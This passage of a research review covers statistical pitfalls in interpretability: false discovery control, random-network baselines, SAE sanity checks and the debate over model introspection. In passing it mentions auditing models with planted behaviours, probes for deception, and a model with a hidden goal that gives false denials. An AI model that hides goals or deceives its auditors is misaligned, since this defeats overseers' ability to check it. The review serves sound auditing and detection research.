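A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a 5% level with 32,768 latents, a latent would need a p-value below about 0.0000015. This keeps the chance of one or more false hits to at most 5%, but it also misses many real effects. Researchers who are exploring can usually tolerate a few false leads, so it makes more sense for them to limit the share of hits that are false.

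Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way to do this in 1995. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ k α / m

and reports the first k results. Here α is the false discovery rate (FDR) the researcher is willing to accept. The reasoning is that if all m latents were unrelated to the label, about m × p_(k) of them would have p-values that small by chance. Dividing that number by k gives a rough estimate of the false share of the list, and the rule keeps the estimate at or below α.

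For example, suppose ten latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and six values above 0.1. With α = 0.1, the first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the researcher reports three latents. Bonferroni's correction at the same level would allow only the first, and an uncorrected 5% test would allow four.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Latents often overlap in meaning, so tests on them may not meet either condition. A stricter version covers any kind of dependence, but for 32,768 latents it divides α by about 11.

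The correction also has to cover every test the researcher ran. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests whether deleting latents that respond to a single token makes the model less likely to produce that token. It applies one Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 208 of its layer-level tests. A researcher who tries five layers and three versions of the label, then corrects only for the 32,768 latents in the best combination, has left out more than 450,000 tests.

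### Fresh data and tests fixed in advance

Researchers often can't say how many possibilities they considered while exploring, particularly if much of the exploration was reading. The number matters less if they test their candidates on fresh data. If exploring one set of transcripts leaves 20 candidates, a test on new transcripts has to correct for multiple comparisons among only those 20, however many possibilities the researcher considered earlier.

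Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. They also state which analyses they planned in advance and which they added after seeing results. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, labels latents by the tests they have passed. A latent associated with a concept is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it passes tests against matched controls, and "causal" only if interventions on it also work. These labels make it harder to present a candidate as validated or causal.

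Fixing the test in advance matters because choices made during the analysis can create the result. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that seems to order 75 social roles from the individual to the large-scale. One test of the ordering keeps the direction fixed, shuffles the roles' labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled labels fit as well as the real ones. This test gave strong evidence for the ordering, but the researchers had used the real labels to build the direction. When they rebuilt the direction from the shuffled labels each time, which gave those labels the same advantage, the evidence was weaker. A search through thousands of latents must likewise repeat the whole selection on each shuffled copy of the data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits also fails to hold when the analysis is changed in equally defensible ways.

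The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 random draws per test and counts the real arrangement as one more, so no p-value can fall below about 0.0001. That is low enough for a handful of tests, but with 32,768 latents and α = 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule would report nothing unless at least 33 latents reached that minimum. Where only a few rearrangements are possible, the researchers rely mainly on a minimum effect size fixed in advance and treat the p-value as supporting evidence.

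### Knockoffs

Another approach compares each latent with a knockoff, an artificial variable that copies the latent's correlations with the other latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this statistical method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Knockoffs are built without using the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real latents contain. If a latent predicts the label no better than its knockoff does, there is little reason to think its link to the label is real.

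Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and recorded the activity of the SAE's 32,768 latents. The method needs more examples than latents, so only the 512 most active latents went into the analysis. A single classifier then received all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights toward zero. Each latent's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

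W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A latent that adds nothing should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins. The number of latents that lose by at least some margin t is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents win by that margin. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR. With q = 0.1, the margin came out at 0.158 and 129 latents passed. (At most 11 can have lost by that much, or the rule would have demanded a larger margin.)

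This is a sensible way to make a list because it limits false entries, but it doesn't limit how many relevant latents are left off. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of highly active latents carry real information about sentiment, which is reasonable, and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations", which doesn't follow. A latent with a weak but real relationship to sentiment could easily fail to beat its knockoff by the required margin. One of two latents that carry the same information could also fail, since the classifier may give most of the weight to the other. Closely correlated latents also need knockoffs that closely resemble them, which makes those knockoffs hard to beat.

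The scores give a better idea of how many of the remaining latents are useless. Of the 383 that failed, 203 beat their knockoffs and at most 180 lost. This split is close enough to even that many of them may be unrelated to sentiment, but weakly related latents would produce a similar split. The 25% figure applies to the latents that were most active on film reviews. It may not apply to the other 32,256, and a latent for something rare, such as concealment, is likely to be among those.

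The guarantee is also approximate. It requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximates as Gaussian (a bell curve). Enkhbayar acknowledges this in the abstract but claims in the introduction to make no assumption of normality. SAE latents are typically zero on most text and positive on the rest, so their distribution is far from a bell curve. Knockoffs are also random, so a second set might select somewhat different latents, and Enkhbayar reports only one set. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences it trained on, so it doesn't test whether the selected latents work on new reviews.

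### A real association may not be the right one

Even a perfect FDR guarantee would apply only to the claim being tested. Enkhbayar tests whether a latent is associated with the label, and acknowledges that association doesn't establish causal importance.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Steering or ablation may push a model's activations in directions that natural text never does. Two models could behave identically on every prompt in a dataset and still respond differently to such an intervention. Unless we can rule that out, no score calculated from those prompts alone can determine what the intervention will do.

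In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the latent with the best association score to zero barely changes this probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they chose the example after seeing their results, but the broader experiments show the same pattern. For ablations that had any effect, an estimate based on the output's sensitivity to small changes in the activations predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on association were correct in 17% to 35%, which is below half partly because a prediction of no effect counts as wrong.

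*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often latents associated with a token also affect its prediction in small Pythia models. The researchers chose 600 latents that were much more active than usual before a particular next token. On separate data, they deleted each latent and checked whether this harmed the prediction of its own token more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents they could test against a matched control, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. Association was therefore informative, but more than half of these latents failed the test.

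Some of those latents may have failed only because the test missed their effects. The researchers checked the test on directions they had constructed to affect a given token. It detected 90% of them on the smaller model, but on the larger one deleting these directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers couldn't validate the test there. When they instead activated latents where they are normally silent, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The 45% that passed the deletion test is therefore not an estimate of how many latents have real effects, and the 55% that failed is not a false discovery rate.

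A real association can also be mislabeled. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text. Such latents might well pass an FDR-controlled test for association with reasoning text, but calling them reasoning latents would be a mistake that no correction for multiple testing can catch.

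### E-values and the size of the pool

Ordinary p-values are poorly suited to exploratory research because they are valid only when the plan for collecting data is fixed in advance. If a researcher checks the p-value after every batch of transcripts and stops once it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive will be well above 5%.

E-values allow this kind of checking. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It is like the money a gambler has after betting $1 against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so ending up with a lot is evidence of an effect. The gambler can also bet all of that money on the next batch of fresh data, so e-values from successive fresh batches can be multiplied together. *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ly, Boehm and colleagues)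 explains how this lets researchers watch the evidence build up and stop early without an intolerable increase in false discoveries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) extends the idea to interventions on a model's internals, including experiments that shift their focus to suspected failures as results come in.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, convert p-values into e-values with the formula

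E = κ p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, so the flexibility has a price.

To test many hypotheses at once, they use a rule called eBH, the e-value counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg. The researcher declares a pool size K, the largest number of hypotheses the search might test, and sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. The rule reports the k largest, for the largest k that satisfies

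k × E_[k] / K ≥ 1/α

where E_[k] is the k-th largest e-value. Suppose that a search produces e-values of 80, 30, 20, 4 and 1, and that α = 0.1, so the left-hand side must reach 10.

| k | k-th e-value | k × e-value | Divided by a pool of 5 | Divided by a pool of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | **12** | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

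The same evidence yields three discoveries with a declared pool of 5 and none with a pool of 20. The researcher would keep all three with a pool of up to 6, only the first with 7 or 8, and none with 9 or more.

The pool has to be declared before the search, and the proof of the guarantee shows why. If the rule reports k hypotheses, each has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false share of the list, so the total false share is at most the sum of αE/K over the false discoveries. The e-value of a hypothesis with no real effect averages at most 1, and there are at most K such hypotheses, so the expected total is at most α. This last step works only if K is a constant. If a researcher stopped searching whenever a lucky e-value turned up, K would be small when a false e-value was large, and the expected total could exceed α.

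Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, eBH works regardless of how the hypotheses are correlated, which suits latents. But with all 32,768 latents in the pool and α = 0.1, a lone discovery would need an e-value of 327,680, or a p-value of about two in a trillion with κ = 0.5. It would be more realistic to explore on one set of data and declare a small pool to test on the next.

### How often AI-led searches are wrong

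AI agents increasingly do the searching, and they can produce hypotheses much faster than people can check them. Madras and colleagues measured how many of these hypotheses are false. In two text tasks and three image tasks, their agents looked for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or the situations in which an image generator draws too many right-handed people.

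The researchers tried five existing search methods, some from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. The simplest is to ask the target model about itself. The most elaborate is an "investigator" agent that keeps a research log and adapts its questions. None of the five uses a statistical test, so the agent decides what counts as a discovery.

There is no official list of these models' habits, so Madras and colleagues retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. To estimate the false discovery rate (FDR), they used the fact that p-values for false patterns should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of the false patterns should therefore have p-values above 0.5, while real patterns rarely will, so doubling the number above 0.5 estimates how many are false.

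The false discovery rates (FDRs) of the unguarded methods were between 0.4 and 0.95, but on individual tasks they ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. In the recipe task, one method had an FDR of 0.08 when a Claude model ran the search and 0.83 when a Gemini model did, so applying any single figure to a new search would be unwise.

Madras and colleagues then added eBH to each method. They used half of the queries to find hypotheses and half to test them on new outputs. This lowered the average FDR to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same total number of queries. On the handedness task, however, the self-report method still had an estimated FDR of 29%, perhaps because some of its hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

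Part of the loss comes from declaring a larger pool of hypotheses than is eventually tested. Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to avoid this. It tests hypotheses in batches, updates their e-values as it goes, and retires a hypothesis when its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches. In DISCO's standard form, the agent that chooses what to test next sees only which broad band each e-value is in, and never the target model's outputs. The number of hypotheses tested therefore depends very little on chance results for any one of them, so DISCO can use the actual number instead of a declared maximum, with a small adjustment to the threshold.

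| Method | True discoveries per run, text | FDR, text | True discoveries per run, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, unguarded | 4.01 | 0.27 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.03 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 0.10 |
| Batch testing with a fixed pool | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0.00 | 6.92 | 0.01 |
| Batch testing, each hypothesis on its own | 7.86 | 0.01 | 5.92 | 0.01 |

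DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the same kind of search with a fixed pool, and more than the unguarded investigator. This more than makes up for the average loss from eBH. The method in the last row corrects only for repeated looks at the same hypothesis, but it did about as well as DISCO, which suggests that much of the improvement on these tasks comes from testing hypotheses during the search. However, that method has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in a simulation where real effects were rare. DISCO did poorly on the task about mirror-image patterns, where it made about one true discovery per run and the unguarded investigator made more than two.

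### Comparable measurements on internals

These figures all concern behaviours, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen if an agent searched through latents, where there are far more candidates and it is less clear what would make a finding false. A model either writes longer recipes in French or it doesn't, but a "deception latent" might be associated with deception without affecting it, and might actually represent fiction.

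No study seems to have measured the FDR of an AI-led search through a model's internals. The closest is a small workshop paper, Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, which used e-values and eBH to test whether latents in GPT-2 small are necessary for a standard task, working out from a sentence about two people which of them received something. The evidence for each latent came from pairs of runs with and without it. Of 89 candidates, six passed at α = 0.05. If the declared pool was 89, the weakest of the six must have had an e-value of at least 297.

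Five of the six latents already had published interpretations that fit the task, which is encouraging. Khera also checked the procedure on an artificial problem with known answers and found no false discoveries in ten runs. But the other 83 candidates weren't necessarily false, for the same reason that Enkhbayar's unselected latents weren't necessarily noise. Gaussian knockoffs made no discoveries on the same data. The two methods test different claims and differ in their ability to detect small effects, so the number of discoveries depends on the method as well as the model.

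### Evidence without a significance test

Some researchers doubt that interpretability is ready for this kind of statistics. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, 2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that a test between hypotheses is useful only when the right answer is likely to be among them. Even a careful physicist comparing theories of why the Sun shines in the 1800s would have left out nuclear fusion. Interpretability may be at a similar stage, since researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right way to describe a model.

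Olah and Jermyn also worry about false rigour. Researchers can measure something precisely, with error bars, when the measure doesn't track the property anyone cares about. In one example from their own team's work on SAEs, a change to the training method looked promising in the summary statistics until somebody inspected the features.

Instead of significance tests, they suggest looking for a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a measurement artefact, which they call the signal of structure. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the observation was convincing without a p-value, and it would have been even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. They think the weights connecting curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1 are similarly convincing, even though people may disagree about what the pattern means.

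The complaint about false rigour has considerable merit. Correcting for hundreds of comparisons makes no practical difference if the pattern had a one-in-a-trillion probability of arising by chance. The results of Guo and colleagues support the complaint too, because strictly controlling the FDR for associations gives precise assurance about something that may not matter for steering. Statisticians also accept that the tools are incomplete. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of the field by Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the work still to be done.

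The statistical reply is that most findings about latents don't resemble Hooke's cells. A typical finding is that the 20 texts on which a latent is most active seem to share a theme. But somebody has usually picked that latent from thousands, and people are good at finding themes in 20 texts. In BERT, people read different meanings into the same directions depending on which collection of text they used. The structure they saw was real, but much of it came from the collection of text.

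Olah and Jermyn recognise this danger and point out that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, can look richly structured just because the image is. They therefore require researchers to rule out every other source of the structure, and admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. This requirement is hard to meet with verbalizers, because their accounts of a model's plans will be detailed and coherent whether or not they are true.

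The two positions also apply to different kinds of claim. A single overwhelming pattern can establish that a model contains some structure, and looking for such patterns is probably a good use of an explorer's time. A list of 129 latents, or a claim that one of them represents deception, depends on many weaker judgements. Some of those will be wrong, and without fresh data or a correction for the number of candidates, a reader can't tell whether five are wrong or a hundred.

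## Checking that a finding belongs to the trained model

A probe can separate positive film reviews from negative ones on fresh data, and the result can survive every correction for multiple comparisons, even if the model hasn't learned to represent sentiment. People who like a film write "wonderful" and people who hate it write "awful", and even an untrained network turns different words into different numbers, so a real pattern in those numbers can come entirely from the text. A deception probe has the same problem if the lies in its dataset use different words from the honest answers.

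### The salmon and the random network

The dead salmon in the 2009 brain scan was shown photographs of people and asked to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then checked whether any of the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Several did, at the 5% level. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the opinion better than chance.

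A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss. A random network starts from the same arbitrary numbers every time a given word appears, so averaging its numbers over a sentence gives a scrambled record of the words. A probe can learn to unscramble some of that record, and collecting more reviews would only make the result more statistically significant.

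*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. One is estimation error, where the result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices such as the random seed or the dataset. The paper describes a case where researchers found a refusal latent using chat-formatted text, but the latent did not generalise to ordinary web text.

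Another is poor fit, where even the best explanation of the chosen kind describes the network badly. For example, if a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, any single direction would misplace some of them. Reporting the best direction without saying how well it fits would hide this.

Several explanations can also fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the test sentences is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest the model is biased, or just "male", which would not. Distinguishing the two requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a male nurse.

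Finally, the researchers may measure something other than what they claim. The usual example is citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes or uses some information, when it shows only that the information is present in the activations. A probe can find information even in the random BERT, which never learned to compute or use it.

### Comparing with random networks instead of guessing

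The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks with the same architecture and see whether the trained one does better. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough for a test at the 5% level. With 100 it is about 0.01. The test doesn't require training another language model, so it takes fairly little compute even for large models.

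In its appendix, *Dead Salmons* applies the test to three standard probing experiments, using 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Against simple guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Much better at every layer | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers are better, and by much less |
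| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160m) | About 100 standard deviations better, even before the first layer | About 25 standard deviations better by the final layers |

The geography experiment is the most informative because some information about location survives randomisation. The researchers kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. So the later layers add some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

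The choice of random network also determines what the test can show. A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings already contains something the model learned, so comparing the model against it can show whether the later layers add anything, but not whether the model learned any geography at all. A fully random network is the better comparison for testing whether it learned any.

BERT may still learn something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and averaging over a whole sentence suits a method that counts words. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, though not enough to be significant.

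A probe that does equally well on a random network can still be useful. If liars reliably use certain words, a probe that detects those words will catch them, but a keyword search might work just as well, and the probe will probably fail when the wording changes. One test by Hollinsworth and colleagues avoids this problem by design. It compares a model with a hidden goal to a model without it when both give the same denial in the same conversation. A random network computes identical activations for both cases, so a probe on it could only guess.

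### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that an SAE can produce interpretable latents from a network that has learned nothing, even though SAEs look safer because they have no labels to fit. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activate the latent. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were words that activate the latent.

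On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared. This supports the idea that the interpretable patterns in a random network come from the words themselves.

The descriptions could still be right, because a latent in a random network may well respond to one particular word, and a description that names the word deserves a high score. The latents differed in how abstract they were. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in the random ones they mostly responded to one or a few. A "deception" latent that is active only on the word "lie" should therefore arouse suspicion, even if its description predicts its activity well.

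The problem isn't universal. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random versions of the smallest models. They also cite earlier work on networks trained on chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, may not correspond to any particular symbol in the game record, so a random network has less meaningful structure in its input to pass along.

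### Known features and partly random SAEs

A high interpretability score might still be reassuring if SAEs reliably found the features that are there. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the true features. Nobody has the information to match these settings for a real model.

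| SAE design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic case, where some features are much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent result. But three of them recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. This is a problem for anyone looking for something rare, such as concealment.

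TopK is the exception. Korznikov and colleagues think that its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK instead applies its limit across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. TopK outperformed the others on another artificial benchmark with correlated features, though by a smaller margin.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, was trained as usual. In another, the encoder's weights were random and the directions were trained. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

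| Version | Variation reproduced | Classifying text with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the classification test. The editing test checks, for instance, whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. On an automated interpretability test, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90.

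Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results a bit when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every measure, and the comparisons in the abstract use the best baseline for each. Across models and layers, the fully trained SAE reproduced significantly more of the variation than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on classification and editing.

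The version that comes closest is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could bring these latents much closer to a feature than chance would. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

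Still, the random encoder result is hard to explain away. About 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, even though random weights determined what each latent responded to.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random TopK SAEs remain competitive on real activations, and inferred that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over. This doesn't quite follow, because if a partly random SAE can score as well as a good one on the standard tests, those scores can't show whether TopK found the real features either. The differences between TopK SAEs trained from different random seeds are a better reason for doubt. In some cases these SAEs share fewer than half of their latents, which would be odd if each had recovered nearly all the real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

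### When causal experiments mislead

A random network has no sensible behaviour to change, so if steering turns a model's denial into a coherent admission, the result can't be the simplest kind of dead salmon, a finding that would also appear in a random network. This is a good reason to value causal experiments, but they can go wrong too. *Dead Salmons* collects several examples from earlier work.

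Models often have more than one route to the same output. When researchers delete a component, others may compensate (the hydra effect). The behaviour then stays the same, so the deleted component appears to have done nothing. This may be why disabling the six attention heads that could trigger refusals in Llama-2 didn't stop the model from refusing.

Suppose a tiny network takes an input of 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting either component alone doesn't change the output, because the other still works. A researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour would find either A alone or B alone, with no reason to prefer one over the other.

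If the researcher instead holds A at 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which a circuit containing only B can't predict. Holding B at 1 in the same way rules out the circuit containing only A. Only a circuit with both predicts every result. In a real model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate rival explanations.

Activation patching (copying activations between runs) can also create an effect by waking up a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would react if it changed. A researcher who patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally, from a true statement into a false one gets:

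(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. This makes the diagonal look like the model's truth direction, even though the model never used it to represent truth. The model stored the information in one place, the patch moved some of it to another, and the later layers responded to the change. Patching the two numbers separately would reveal the mistake, but in a real model the researcher doesn't know where to split the direction.

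### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to hope that research on circuits can still establish facts about a model even if several circuits can explain one behaviour. The researchers studied a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. Using an automated method on five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and frequency range.

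The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but the model did not seem to handle the two separately. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common tokens without disrupting the task. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency returned different circuits, which suggests that the method picks one of many equivalent descriptions more or less arbitrarily.

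To check that these tests can detect when two circuits differ, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. They deleted components and confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two tasks. Their method detected the difference in these models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different-looking circuits needn't mean different mechanisms, at least for copying and, in a smaller replication, for subject-verb agreement. They don't dispute that circuits are non-unique. Copying is very different from deception, and their tests would miss specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component. Even so, if a search returns one circuit for lies about money and another for lies about safety, it makes sense to test each circuit on the other's cases before concluding that the model has two mechanisms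 for lying.

They also found that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on how it is scored. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

### A striking finding and its rivals

The follow-up to Jack Lindsey's 2025 introspection experiments shows how these problems affect a finding that attracted a lot of attention. If a model could reliably report its own internal states, auditors could learn a lot by asking it. Lindsey tested this with a method that Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to digital neurosurgery. He told a model that somebody might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked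 whether it noticed anything.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an injected thought about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports when nothing had been injected. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the experiments, says that the model reported an injected thought immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. The paper also warns that the rest of the model's description might be made up.

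Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than reporting that an injection happened. Adding a direction for "ocean" makes a model more likely to say words about the ocean, so the model could name the right concept without noticing anything about its own state. Researchers call this causal bypassing. It is harder to explain a report of an injection this way, since the direction for "ocean" has no obvious connection to the idea of having a thought injected.

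*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers a different explanation for the reports. The researchers asked models to answer YES or NO to whether they had detected an injected thought, and measured how strongly the model favoured YES:

ΔL = score(YES) − score(NO)

Strong injections in early layers raised this number, but they also raised it for other yes/no questions, regardless of topic. The injections made the models more inclined to say yes, and this accounted for all of the apparent detection in the experiment.

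Lindsey's near-zero false positive rate doesn't rule out a general push towards YES from the injection. His control trials had no injection, so they show only that the model seldom claims to notice a thought when nothing has disturbed it. To test the effect of the disturbance itself, researchers need to inject the same direction and ask about something unrelated. However, Claude answered in its own words and sometimes named the concept, which a general push towards YES wouldn't produce. A sceptic would therefore need one explanation for the report and another for the name.

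Other results are mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a replication of the detection result in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and evidence that models can notice that something is wrong but make up what it is. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who used a little extra training to get models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts they hadn't trained on, with no false positives. The paper treats this as a sign that models have more of the ability than they normally show. But the training may have created much of the ability, in which case the result is weak evidence about the original model.

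In the review *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the most promising models because only the companies that make them have access to the activations. Shiller therefore thinks it is up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

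That seems a fair place to put the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that Claude's reports were an artefact, and a result in a small open model may not hold in a much larger one. But after a year of work, the original observation supports a narrower claim than it first seemed to, namely that some models sometimes correctly report an injection. Whether they do so by monitoring their own states is still unknown.

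### A checklist

Lee and colleagues ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, and researchers who are exploring can likewise skip most of these steps until they have a claim to defend.

1. **State the claim.** Write down whether it is that the activations contain some information, that training put it there, or that the model uses it. Each needs different evidence.
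2. **Rule out chance.** Use fresh data, and correct for the number of candidates.
3. **Compare with random networks.** Run the whole analysis on at least 20 of them and report how much better the trained model does. For a claim about SAE latents, train partly random SAEs as well.
4. **Control for the disturbance.** When steering or injecting, try random directions of the same size, and ask questions that the claim says should be unaffected.
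5. **Intervene in several ways.** Add, remove and swap the supposed cause, alone and together with likely backups. Don't treat one failed deletion as proof that a component is irrelevant.
6. **Repeat the search.** Change the seed, the dataset and the wording, and keep what recurs. If two searches give different answers, test each on the other's cases.
7. **Predict something new.** Name the best rival explanation, find a case where it predicts different behaviour, and write down the expected result before running the test.

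## Testing search strategies on models with planted behaviours

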